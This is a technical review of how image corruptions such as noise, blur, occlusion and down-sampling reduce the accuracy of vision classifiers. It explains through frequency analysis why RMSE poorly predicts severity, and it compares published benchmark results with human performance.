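Brightness at level 1, Gaussian noise at level 1 and defocus blur at level 3 all have an RMSE of about 20 on COCO pictures, but they reduce a classifier's accuracy by very different amounts. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, report that a DenseNet-161 correctly classifies 79.2% of clean photographs from a hundred ImageNet classes. At these same settings, its accuracy is 76.0% with brightening, 59.1% with noise and 32.0% with blur.

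The blur has a fixed width in pixels, so its RMSE is probably higher on these photographs than on COCO's, which have more pixels. But even at level 1, defocus cuts accuracy to 55.5%, lower than the 59.7% that remains after brightening at level 4. Much of the gap comes from the scale of the detail that each corruption changes.

### Spatial frequency and Parseval's theorem

The brightness along one row of pixels in a photograph can be plotted as a curve. However jagged the curve is, it equals a sum of regular waves with different heights and starting points. The spatial frequency of a wave is the number of cycles it completes across the picture. A sky that darkens gradually from one side to the other consists mostly of waves with one or two cycles, while reproducing fur takes waves with dozens. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the finest possible wave alternates between light and dark pixels and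 has 112 cycles. The term at frequency zero is constant and equals the average brightness. In a whole picture the waves run in every direction, and the Fourier transform calculates the strength of each one.

The same calculation works on the error, the corrupted picture minus the clean one. Write $e_i$ for the error at pixel $i$ of one colour channel, $n$ for the number of pixels and $E_k$ for the strength of wave $k$ in the error, scaled so that the transform preserves lengths. Parseval's theorem states that

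$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i^2=\sum_{k}|E_k|^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}|E_k|^2.$$

If you multiply two different waves pixel by pixel and add up the results, you get zero. The waves therefore act like perpendicular axes, and their squared lengths add as in Pythagoras's theorem, but in many dimensions. This makes the MSE the total error energy over all frequencies, so it doesn't show which frequencies the error came from.

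A uniform brightness shift puts all its energy at frequency zero and leaves every other wave in the photograph exactly as it was. White noise, which gives each pixel its own independent random number, has the same expected energy at every frequency. Blur works differently, because it adds nothing of its own. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which multiplies each wave $X_k$ in the clean picture by some factor $H_k$. The error is

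$$E_k=(H_k-1)X_k.$$

Blur multiplies each wave in an image by a factor that is close to 1 for coarse waves and close to 0 for fine ones, so the error is mostly lost fine detail. Its size depends on how much fine detail the original image had, so blurring a cloudless sky gives an RMSE near zero.

### How little of the pixel variance is fine detail

In photographs, coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones. A common approximation is that the power of a wave falls as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is its frequency. Suppose this holds exactly between 1 and 112 cycles per image. There are also more waves at higher frequencies, since those at frequency $f$ lie on a ring with circumference $2\pi f$. The variance between two frequencies is then proportional to

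$$\int_{f_1}^{f_2}\frac{1}{f^2}\,2\pi f\,df=2\pi\ln\frac{f_2}{f_1}.$$

Each octave, or doubling of frequency, therefore holds the same variance. The range from 1 to 112 cycles spans about 6.8 octaves, so the top one, from 56 to 112, holds about 15% of the total. If the photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 60, their variance is 3,600, and removing the top octave gives an MSE of about 529 and an RMSE of about 23.

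White noise with a standard deviation of 23 has the same RMSE, but its energy lies in different places:

| Cycles per image | Variance in the photograph | Variance removed by the blur | Variance added by the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56–112 | 529 | 529 | 397 |
| 28–56 | 529 | 0 | 99 |
| 14–28 | 529 | 0 | 25 |
| 7–14 | 529 | 0 | 6 |
| 1–7 | 1,485 | 0 | 2 |

Three quarters of all the waves are in the top octave, so most of the noise is there too. At this strength, though, the noise is still weaker than the photograph's fine detail. A classifier could in principle recover that detail from the noisy image, whereas the blur has erased it.

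Noise needs a much higher RMSE than blur to make the same range of detail unusable. The strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, with a standard deviation of 97, is stronger than this idealised photograph at every frequency above about 23 cycles. The strongest defocus blur, a disc with a radius of 10 pixels, leaves little contrast above about 14 cycles, and removing everything above that frequency gives an RMSE of only about 40. Real photographs often have weaker fine detail than the $1/f^2$ rule implies, which would lower the RMSE of blur further.

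### Why losing fine detail can cost so much

The amount of variance in a frequency band is a poor guide to how useful that band is for classification. ImageNet has many classes, such as some dog breeds, that can share an outline and differ mainly in texture. A classifier that relies on texture loses its main evidence when blur removes 15% of the variance, even though the dog's outline is still clearly visible.

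In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet pictures to measure how much class information each end of the frequency spectrum holds. Networks that received only high frequencies got more than 50% right, using detail that people could hardly see, and networks that received only low frequencies got more than 30% right from pictures that looked like blobs of colour. Both ends are therefore useful for classification, and nothing in training on ordinary photographs discourages a network from depending on the fragile high frequencies.

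*Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) reports an early large test of four networks of the time on 10,000 distorted ImageNet photographs, ten per class. Accuracy fell quickly in all four as blur or noise increased. At a noise standard deviation of 90, the networks averaged below 20% accuracy, though people could still recognise the pictures easily. Dodge and Karam suggest that blur lowers accuracy by removing texture.

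The same networks coped well with lower contrast, which fits the frequency explanation. Halving the contrast of the idealised photograph around its mean gives an RMSE of 30, more than removing the top octave does, but it weakens every wave by the same factor and so keeps the pattern. Dodge and Karam also call the networks surprisingly resilient to compression, which is debatable in terms of RMSE. With JPEG2000, where they set the compression level directly by PSNR, accuracy began to fall once PSNR dropped below 30 dB, an RMSE of only about 8.

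*DeepCorrect* (Borkar and Karam, 2017) tested which filters in AlexNet are most disturbed by blur and noise. Borkar and Karam replaced one filter's output on a corrupted image with its output on the clean image, then measured how much accuracy recovered. In the first layer, blur mostly affected filters that respond to edges and fine stripes and ignore colour. Noise affected both those filters and ones that respond to blobs of colour. Averaged over six levels of each corruption, AlexNet's accuracy was similarly low on blur (23.1%) and noise (23.8%), while ResNet-18's was higher on blur (38.4%) than on noise (32.6%).

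### Most of the loss from blur comes from training

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, found that a little extra training recovers most of the accuracy lost to blur, even though blur destroys information. They trained VGG-16, a standard network of the time, for three more passes through ImageNet with blurred pictures added. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the right label is among the network's five best guesses. Blur sizes are in pixels, on pictures whose shorter side is 384.

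| Test pictures | Original network (%) | Retrained on sharp pictures and four defocus sizes (%) | Retrained only on defocus with radius 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 90.6 | 16.1 |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.5 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0 | 87.0 | 88.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 60.5 |
| Horizontal motion, length 8 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 28.0 |

With mixed training, defocus at radius 8 lowers accuracy by less than four points instead of thirty. The blurred pictures therefore still held nearly all the information needed for this fairly lenient test. Mixed training didn't help with every kind of blur, and accuracy on horizontal motion blur fell slightly.

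More distortion can raise accuracy, as with the CIFAR-10 networks trained on noise. The network that had adapted to heavy blur classifies only 16.1% of sharp pictures correctly, and blurring them raises its accuracy by 72 percentage points.

Input size also affects how much blur reduces accuracy. The original VGG-16 gets 61.0% of the heavily blurred pictures right when their shorter side is scaled to 256 pixels, but 22.5% when it is scaled to 512. It does equally well on sharp pictures at both sizes. Enlarging a blurred picture spreads its remaining detail over more pixels, so the network's small filters cover even less variation.

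Scaling, rather than network design, may also explain some of a capsule network's advantage over standard networks on noisy pictures. *Effects of Degradations on Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Roy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) compared the two types; a capsule network groups its units into small bundles. The capsule network held up far better against noise, even with most pixels turned black or white. But Roy and colleagues added the damage before resizing each picture, to 104×104 pixels for the capsule network and at least 224×224 for the others. Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels and so removes much of the noise.

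### Noise at one frequency at a time

Yin and colleagues tested whether frequency matters by adding a single wave of fixed size to each test picture and changing only its frequency. On ImageNet the wave had an $L_2$ length of 15.7 in each colour channel, which is an RMSE of about 18 on the 0–255 scale. They measured a ResNet-50's error rate on the whole validation set for each wave, covering frequencies up to about 31 cycles per image.

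Every wave had the same RMSE, but the error rates varied widely. A normally trained network was robust to the lowest frequencies but failed badly on the rest, with error above 90% for some waves that left the picture easy to recognise. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, and it fits the benchmark results for brightness and fog, which change pixels a lot but mostly at low frequencies.

Training with Gaussian noise made the network much more robust to high-frequency perturbations and less robust to those at the very lowest frequencies. Adversarial training had a similar effect on CIFAR-10. To check this, Yin and colleagues filtered random noise into a band and rescaled it to a fixed RMSE of about 64. The normally trained network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, but far more errors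 than either when it contained only high ones. In an earlier test that they cite, adversarial training also did harm on a real corruption, lowering accuracy on the strongest contrast change in CIFAR-10-C from 85.7% to 55.3%.

They summarise each corruption by the share of its squared error that lies at high frequencies,

$$\frac{\|F(c(x)-x)\|^2}{\|c(x)-x\|^2},$$

where $F$ is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. The $L_2$ distance, and hence RMSE, uses only the denominator. Across the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, noise training and adversarial training tended to help where this share was high and to hurt where it was low.

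Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption and trained a network on it. Accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, and it fell at every milder level too, although the training should have helped if only the spectrum mattered. A spectrum records how strong each wave is but not where its crests lie, and their positions determine whether the waves add up to an edge, a cloud or shapeless grain. Independent noise also doesn't reduce contrast as the fog program does.

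In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies to which networks were most sensitive depended on the dataset, training method and architecture. They measured sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the gradient of a network's output with respect to its input pixels.

### OpticsBench: blurs matched in sharpness

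Two blurs of the same overall size can also differ in frequency content. A real lens spreads a distant point of light into a small patch called the blur kernel. ImageNet-C's defocus kernel is a uniform disc, the same for all colours. Real lenses produce less regular shapes. Astigmatism stretches the point along a line, coma gives it a comet-like tail and trefoil gives it three arms. In spherical aberration, light through the edge of the lens focuses at a different distance from light through the centre.

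Müller and colleagues built OpticsBench to test whether such shapes matter when the amount of blur is similar. For each of the five defocus levels in ImageNet-C, they adjusted the lens kernels in small steps until they found the best overall fit to the disc. They compared the following:

- The frequency at which half the contrast survives (MTF50) and the area under the curve of surviving contrast against frequency, in four directions.
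- The SSIM and PSNR between the two kernels.
- SSIM and PSNR on two test charts at 224×224 pixels, one with a slanted edge and one with randomly scattered discs.
- MTF50 and acutance, a measure of perceived sharpness, on the chart with the discs.

The match is therefore a compromise between many criteria, and it uses charts in place of photographs. It does not guarantee equal RMSE on every ImageNet picture. It also does not match colour, because the lens kernels differ between red, green and blue and can produce coloured fringes.

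Normally trained networks reach clean accuracies of 78.0% (EfficientNet-B0) and 82.6% (ResNet-101) on the hundred-class version of ImageNet.

| Blur | EfficientNet-B0, level 2 (%) | EfficientNet-B0, level 5 (%) | ResNet-101, level 2 (%) | ResNet-101, level 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus disc | 46.4 | 13.9 | 51.8 | 22.4 |
| Astigmatism | 36.5 | 11.0 | 49.2 | 21.2 |
| Coma | 44.1 | 20.3 | 52.8 | 32.3 |
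| Defocus and spherical | 39.9 | 12.8 | 50.4 | 22.2 |
| Trefoil | 46.8 | 22.1 | 52.9 | 30.6 |

Across all five networks and all five severity levels, accuracy on a lens blur ranges from 10.0 points below to 9.9 points above accuracy on the matching disc. These gaps are large for blurs that the benchmark treats as equal, but they are much smaller than the 38-point drop in ResNet-101's accuracy on the disc between severity levels 1 and 5. So the matched measures capture most of what makes a blur harmful, and shape and colour account for some of the rest. Imperfect matches may also explain part of the gap.

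Training on the lens kernels raised a ResNeXt-50's average accuracy over the five blurs at level 3 from 24.9% to 54.4%. Accuracy rose by 24 points on the disc blur, which was absent from training, and by 28 to 33 points on the other four.

### Newer architectures and real lenses

In a later extension, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, ran about 70 networks on OpticsBench with all thousand ImageNet classes. Some of the averages over the four lens blurs and five levels are:

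| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on OpticsBench (%) | Accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, large | 76.0 | 48.8 | 27.2 |
| ConvNeXt, large | 80.1 | 49.9 | 30.2 |
| Swin v2, base | 80.3 | 49.0 | 31.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9 | 41.0 | 35.9 |
| MobileNet v3, large | 71.7 | 32.3 | 39.4 |

ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and ConvNeXt is a modern version of the older convolutional design. All three lose less accuracy than ResNet-50, but blur still reduces their accuracy by more than a third. Training matters as well as architecture, since a suitably trained ResNet-50 performs about as well as the large ConvNeXt. These designs date from 2022 or earlier, and the tested versions were trained only on ImageNet, so the results may not apply to models trained on billions of web images.

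A network that is robust to defocus blur is not necessarily robust to other blurs. When Müller and colleagues ranked the networks at level 4, the Kendall correlation between the defocus ranking and the rankings for the lens blurs averaged a surprisingly low 0.21. The same level 4 comparison in the 2023 results gives 0.6 to 0.8, but those results cover only five networks, which is too few to be conclusive.

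The extension also tests blur at the strengths that real lenses produce. Müller and colleagues took 718 published lens designs, picked 100 that cover the full range of quality, and computed each lens's kernels at five distances from its centre. On the hundred-class pictures, twelve networks averaged 81.0% accuracy without the blur and 67.8% with it. The large ConvNeXt lost 9 points and the large ViT lost 13, but on the heavier blur of OpticsBench, ConvNeXt lost more than ViT (28 points versus 26).

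Average accuracy correlated strongly with lens quality, measured as MTF50 averaged over positions in the picture (Pearson 0.86, Kendall 0.81). A measure based on frequency can therefore work well across many shapes of blur. RMSE also rises as a lens gets blurrier and might do nearly as well on the same pictures, so this result doesn't show that MTF50 is better. There is also no obvious way to use MTF50 to rank blur against noise or fog.

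### A blur of one pixel and AI-generated images

How much fine detail matters also depends on the task. Detectors of AI-generated images classify a picture as real or generated. Both kinds of picture can show the same objects, so these detectors rely on faint statistical traces in texture, colour and frequency content.

In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 253,200 pictures, half real and half from 26 recent image generators, and trained a detector on a small part of them. The detector labels about 88% of unaltered test pictures correctly. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel lowers that to about 60%, and a two-pixel blur lowers it to close to the 50% that guessing would give.

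The same two blurs lower DenseNet-161's accuracy on ImageNet pictures from 79.2% to 67.1% and 51.0%. The one-pixel blur, which has an RMSE of about 24 in the idealised photograph, causes a moderate loss of accuracy in naming objects but removes about three quarters of the detector's advantage over guessing in spotting generated pictures.

Ding and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the loss of fine texture and high-frequency evidence. Training on blurred pictures might recover some of the accuracy, as it did for VGG-16, but there may be less to recover. The one-pixel blur leaves about 29% of the contrast at half the maximum frequency and less than 1% at the maximum, so it almost entirely removes traces that exist only in the finest detail.

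## Occlusion and down-sampling: lost content and lost resolution

Occlusion removes everything in one part of an image and leaves the rest sharp, while down-sampling stores the whole scene with fewer pixels. Either can remove the object that the classifier has to name, and then training can't help. ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions include pixelation, a kind of down-sampling, but not plain occlusion, so correlations between RMSE and accuracy loss across those 15 are not evidence of how the two relate when an object is covered.

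### The RMSE of a patch

Suppose a patch covers a fraction $f$ of the $N$ values in a picture, and let $D$ be the root-mean-square difference between the patch and what it hides. The covered values add $fND^2$ to the sum of squared errors and the rest add nothing, so

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{fND^2}{N}=fD^2,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{f}\,D.$$

If $D$ stays the same, RMSE is proportional to the square root of the covered area, so a patch over a quarter of the picture has half the RMSE of one over all of it.

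For a plain patch of value $v$ over content with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, $D^2=(v-m)^2+s^2$. Take a greyscale picture in which the patch covers a quarter of the area, and let the hidden part have a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 50:

| Patch | $D$ | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| White (255) | 153 | 77 |
| Black (0) | 121 | 60 |
| Mid-grey (128) | 53 | 27 |
| Average of the hidden part (110) | 50 | 25 |

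All four patches hide exactly the same pixels, but the RMSE varies threefold. It is lowest for the patch that blends in best.

The position of a patch can matter a great deal without affecting RMSE. An 80×80 patch covers 12.8% of a 224×224 photograph, and with $D=60$ its RMSE is 21 whether it covers a toucan or the leaves beside it, though only the first placement hides the bird. A classifier might still guess "toucan" from the rainforest, but a parrot covered on the same branch would give an identical picture.

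*A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) examines a real case of patches that mostly miss the labeled object, since few ImageNet labels depend on a face. Classifiers trained on photographs with the faces blurred or covered lost less than 1% in accuracy, and covering reduced accuracy slightly more than blurring. A network trained only on unaltered photographs might lose more.

### Colour and texture

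In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) drew stripes in the same places on 80 ImageNet photographs, using black, a colour from the object or a colour from the scene. Black is far from most colours in a photograph, so the black stripes probably produced the highest RMSE.

Older convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, did worst with black and best with scene colours, as expected from RMSE. Transformers cut the picture into patches and can combine information from any of them. Two of the three did worst with scene colours, as people did. I put little weight on the differences among transformers because they were small, and with 80 pictures an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The pattern for convolutional networks is more reliable because it held for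 horizontal, vertical and diagonal stripes.

An occluder's texture also affects accuracy. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, filled masks with plain grey, smoke, vegetation or rubble and laid them over photographs of 196 kinds of car. Vegetation and rubble lowered the accuracy of a DINOv2 classifier more than smoke or grey did. RMSE also rises with texture, because a patch's own variation adds to $D^2$. In the example above, a leafy patch with the average colour of the hidden part and a standard deviation of 50 has an RMSE of 35 instead of 25, which is still well below the 60 of a plain black patch.

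Gijzen and colleagues then had a program find the occluder and paint it grey before classification. This helped even though it restored none of the hidden car, so part of the harm from an occluder comes from the misleading pattern it adds. Combined with a choice among networks trained for different amounts of cover, the grey paint raised the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage by 23.7 points over a network trained on unobstructed cars. Each network did best near the upper end of the coverage range it was trained on, much like the CIFAR-10 networks trained on noise.

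### Dropping patches at random or from the object

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided each 224×224 ImageNet image into 196 squares and blacked some out. With a random half of the squares blacked out, ResNet-50's accuracy was 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, reached 70%. The larger DeiT-B still classified 37% of images correctly with 90% of each image blacked out.

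For a black patch, $D$ is the root-mean-square value of the hidden pixels, about 135 in a typical photograph. Blacking out half the picture therefore gives an RMSE of about 95, and blacking out nine tenths gives about 128. The transformer was much more accurate at an RMSE of 128 than ResNet-50 was at 95.

Naseer and colleagues compared each network's final features for an image before and after parts of it were removed. With half the image missing, the correlation between the two sets of features was 0.77 for the transformer DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50. DeiT-B's later layers concentrated on the squares that remained. Its advantage shrinks when the missing squares are larger than its input patches.

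They also dropped squares from the object first, using another network to locate it. Half of the foreground information can be in 10% of the pixels, and blacking out those pixels gives an RMSE of only about 43. Transformers kept their lead over ResNet-50 whether the object or the background was removed first. *CODI* (2026) introduces a method for training transformers without labels and runs similar tests, masking either random patches or those that receive the most attention. The method keeps a clear advantage when the most-attended patches are masked, and its advantage grows under random masking as more of the image is hidden.

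### Scattered and solid cover

van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, varied the pattern of the cover while fixing its amount. They hid exactly 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of each picture with the same grey. By the formula, patterns with equal coverage have nearly equal RMSE. In a photograph with a standard deviation of 60 around a mid-grey average, it is about 54 at 80% coverage, whatever the pattern.

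A large CLIP-style transformer classified 81.0% of the uncovered pictures correctly. At about 80% coverage, its accuracy fell by 21.6 points when the cover formed six vertical bars and by 60.2 points when it formed thin streaks of "rain". Occlusions with equal RMSE can therefore reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

The pattern also affects the comparison between architectures. The table gives average accuracy over all coverage levels as a share of clean accuracy, for two CLIP models that both score 34.8% on clean pictures:

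| Grey cover | Convolutional, RN50x4 (%) | Transformer, ViT-B/16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Snow (specks 1–3 pixels in diameter) | 38.2 | 60.0 |
| Rain | 32.6 | 54.7 |
| Random cells of a grid | 48.9 | 64.5 |
| Six bars | 50.0 | 54.5 |
| One block growing from the left | 72.2 | 74.8 |

The transformer has a large lead when the occlusion is scattered but only a slight one when it is a single block, so Naseer's random squares favour transformers. The vehicle results come from single runs on a small private collection, with about 30 test pictures for each of 18 classes, but gaps of 20 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

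Scattered specks probably hide less of the important content, because at moderate coverage a missing pixel usually has visible neighbours from which a program could estimate its value. But specks also add false edges everywhere, which disturbs the fine detail that networks rely on, while bars leave whole strips of the vehicle untouched.

Scores relative to clean accuracy need care here, as they did for detectors. When van Woerden and colleagues trained a new final layer for another CLIP model, its clean accuracy rose from 55.6% to 88.0% and its relative score in snow fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. Multiplying the two gives an average accuracy in snow of 30.0% before and 31.7% after, so the relative score fell because clean accuracy rose while accuracy in snow barely changed.

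### Shrinking and enlarging

Down-sampling tests usually shrink a picture and then enlarge it to the network's input size. To shrink it by a factor of four, a program can keep every fourth pixel or replace each 4×4 block with its average. Keeping every fourth pixel causes aliasing, in which fine patterns turn into false coarse ones. For example, vertical stripes that repeat every 5 pixels reappear as stripes that repeat every 20. Averaging still produces these false stripes, but with a quarter of the contrast.

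Enlarging an image adds no detail, but the new pixels still need values. Repeating each pixel produces visible blocks, while bilinear and bicubic interpolation blend neighbouring pixels. ImageNet-C's pixelation shrinks the image by averaging pixels, then enlarges it by repeating them. RMSE depends on these choices and is defined only when the two images have the same size.

*LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) tested 66 versions of models that choose the label whose text description best fits the picture, using pictures from 15 datasets that were shrunk with bicubic interpolation and enlarged again. The accuracies below are for one of these models, the transformer EVA-B/16. The RMSE values are calculated for the idealised photograph from the previous section, assuming that shrinking removes exactly the waves too fine for the smaller grid.

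| Width after shrinking (pixels) | RMSE, idealised photograph | EVA-B/16 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | 0 | 69.6 |
| 128 | 21 | 68.8 |
| 64 | 31 | 65.2 |
| 32 | 38 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 45 | 28.1 |

Accuracy falls by 4.4 points over the first 31 units of RMSE and by 37 points over the next 14. Once the fine waves are gone, removing the coarse ones adds little to RMSE, but it removes the outlines that the model still relies on.

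Larger models held up better on average, and versions built for larger input images did worse than their 224-pixel counterparts. Pathak and colleagues also found a real model whose relative score overstated its robustness, much like the constant classifier's. On 100 kinds of aircraft, its accuracy was 2.7% at full size and 1% at 16 pixels, which is chance level, but it ranked among the most robust models because it had kept 37% of its accuracy.

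### Object size and the training resolution

The width of the object matters more for classification than the width of the whole picture. Shrinking a picture from 224 to 32 pixels wide reduces a toucan that filled the frame to about 30 pixels, but reduces one that was 28 pixels wide to only 4. RMSE over the whole picture can be similar in the two cases because it also includes the background.

Networks are sensitive to object size even when no detail is missing. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, explain why. Standard training cuts out random regions and enlarges them to 224 pixels, whereas testing uses most of the picture. An object in a test picture therefore appears, on average, about 0.8 times as large as in training. They ran a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels on test pictures of other sizes, without scaling them back to 224:

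| Test size (pixels) | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 320 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 29.4 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 76.6 |

Accuracy peaks at 288 pixels, where objects are about 1.3 times as large as at 224, roughly cancelling the mismatch in object size. At 64 pixels, the network has less detail, smaller objects and unfamiliar internal values. Its last feature grid shrinks from 7×7 to 2×2, and the share of zeros after averaging over that grid rises from 0.5% to 29.8%. Enlarging the picture first would correct the object size and the grid but would not restore the missing detail. EVA-B/16 lost only 4 points at 64 pixels with enlargement, while ResNet-50 lost 48 without it. The two models differ in many other ways, so this gap is only a rough indication of how much size mismatch can matter.

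Retraining separates the two causes better, because the test pictures stay the same. Touvron and colleagues adjusted only the last layers of their ResNet-50 for 320-pixel pictures, which raised accuracy at that size from 78.3% to 79.8%. For heavily shrunken pictures, Pathak and colleagues added trainable values to frozen models. At 16 pixels, this raised the accuracy of MetaCLIP, another model that matches pictures to text, from 23.4% to 30.2%, but raised EVA-B/16's by only 3 points, to 31.3%. The loss from mismatch was at least as large as these gains, and stronger retraining might recover more. Programs that invent plausible detail while enlarging pictures reduced accuracy. Even the best of the five in the main comparison lowered EVA-B/16's accuracy at 16 pixels from 25.0% to 20.9%.

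### Four accuracy curves

Wang, Chen and Qian (2022), in *Semantic Guided Level-Category Hybrid Prediction Network for Hierarchical Image Classification*, applied noise, motion blur, down-sampling and occlusion to the same bird photographs and ran one classifier on the altered images. They used its answers to relabel the images and did not plot accuracy for each corruption. Bakhshi Germi, Rahtu and Huttunen (2021), in *Selective Probabilistic Classifier Based on Hypothesis Testing*, tested a ResNet-18 with blur, noise, lighting changes and a black patch, but not down-sampling. They measured how well the network could reject doubtful answers, which lighting changes harmed most, whereas brightness does the least harm on ImageNet-C. Such rankings depend on the chosen corruption strengths, so full curves across strengths are more informative.

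*Learning Degraded Image Classification with Restoration Data Fidelity* (Lin, 2021) provides a full curve for noise on Caltech-256, which has 257 categories. The table combines this curve with results for other models. The shapes of the curves are informative, although their heights are not comparable.

| Corruption | Classifier | Accuracy (%) as strength rises |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 | ResNet-50 | 83, 63, 30, 10, 4, 2 |
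| Defocus, radius 0, 3, 4 and 10 pixels | ResNet-101 | 83, about 60, 52, 22 |
| Bars covering 0%, 80% and 100% | Large CLIP-style transformer | 81, 59, about 6 |
| Down-sampling to 224, 128, 64, 32 and 16 pixels | EVA-B/16 | 70, 69, 65, 54, 28 |

The last figure for the bars is what guessing gives, since every picture is then plain grey.

Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as noise increases, falling most steeply between 0.1 and 0.2. Defocus causes much of its accuracy loss by a radius of only 3 pixels. With bars, accuracy declines slowly at first and then drops sharply. Each step of down-sampling reduces accuracy more than the previous one.

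The accuracy-loss curves still have different shapes when plotted against RMSE instead of strength, so a single conversion from RMSE to accuracy loss would have to fit all of them. RMSE is roughly proportional to strength for noise, but for bars it grows with $\sqrt{f}$, so at 80% coverage RMSE has reached 89% of its final value and accuracy loss only 29%. Blur and averaging can at most reduce the photograph to its average colour, so their RMSE cannot exceed the photograph's standard deviation, which is 60 in the idealised case. Noise has no such limit before clipping.

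### When the label is gone

A wrong answer is the model's fault only if the corrupted picture still contains enough information to give the right one. Write $P(y\mid c(x))$ for the probability of label $y$ given the corrupted picture. The best possible classifier always picks the likeliest label, so its accuracy is

$$A^*=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_y P(y\mid c(x))\right].$$

The gap $A^*-A$ between the best achievable accuracy $A^*$ and a model's accuracy $A$ is due to the model. Errors that even the best classifier would make are due to the image. For example, if a corruption turns a toucan photograph and a parrot photograph into identical pictures, no classifier can get both right.

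Nobody can calculate $A^*$ for real photographs, but the accuracy of any classifier or person on the corrupted pictures is a lower bound for it, apart from sampling error. At a noise level of 0.5, Lin's ResNet-50 scored 1.65% after training on clean pictures and 66.4% after training that included noisy ones, so at least 65 of the 82 points lost to the noise were recoverable. Lin's own method reached 72.4%, but that version was given the difference between the restored and the clean picture, so its score doesn't count as a bound.

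At least two thirds of the labels are still recoverable under this noise, even though its RMSE is about 128 before clipping. The grey square over the toucan can make all of them unrecoverable with an RMSE of 21.

Blur gives a similar result. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), a network's accuracy on strongly blurred pictures rose from about 20% to above 80% when 10–20% of its training pictures were blurred.

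These results cast doubt on relabelling by machine. Wang and colleagues gave each damaged bird photograph the finest label (order, family or species) that their classifier still got right. This is sensible because a small or half-hidden bird may be identifiable only as some kind of duck. About half of the 11,788 pictures kept a species label. However, the classifier had trained on undamaged pictures, and the noise settings ran from 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, Lin's ResNet-50 scored 30% without noise training and 75% with it, so many of the lost species labels were probably still recoverable.

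Discarding a whole severity level, as *SwordBench* does with level 5 of ImageNet-C, is also too coarse a filter, because the largest DINOv2 model still classifies most of those images correctly. Images too corrupted to recognize have to be identified individually.

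## Severity measured against human vision

People can often tell by looking whether a corrupted picture is still recognisable, so severity could also be measured by how much people can still see. A model would then be required to handle any corruption that people can handle. This scale doesn't predict how many mistakes a particular network will make, but it helps decide which mistakes are excusable.

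### People and networks on the same pictures

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with three networks of the time on twelve kinds of distortion, most at seven or eight strengths. Volunteers in a dark laboratory saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or clock. Each experiment had only three to six observers, but the experiments together collected 82,880 answers.

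People and networks did about equally well on greyscale and false-colour pictures. People did better on the other distortions, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for noise, blur and rotation. As the pictures got worse, the networks also gave certain answers oddly often; for example, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every picture with strong noise.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, each on a single distortion. The table compares the accuracy of people and two of these networks at intermediate distortion strengths. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 6.25%.

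| Test pictures | People (%) | Network trained on ordinary colour pictures (%) | Network trained on uniform noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 88.5 | 96.7 | 8.1 |
| Contrast reduced to 5% | 47.6 | 13.1 | 29.0 |
| Coarse detail only (blur) | 49.8 | 21.1 | 20.6 |
| Fine detail only | 48.5 | 18.9 | 6.6 |
| Uniform noise | 45.6 | 6.2 | 80.3 |
| Rotation by 90° | 78.5 | 36.5 | 8.0 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | not tested | 6.1 | 6.2 |

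The noise-trained network is far better than people on the kind of noise it was trained on, but it performs at chance on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white and looks much like the training noise to a person. Broader training didn't fix this, as networks trained on every distortion except one of the two noises were only 11% to 14% accurate on the one left out.

Matching corruptions by how hard they are for people doesn't make them equally hard for a network. People's accuracy is between 46% and 50% on low contrast, blur, fine detail and uniform noise, but the ordinary network's ranges from 6% to 21%.

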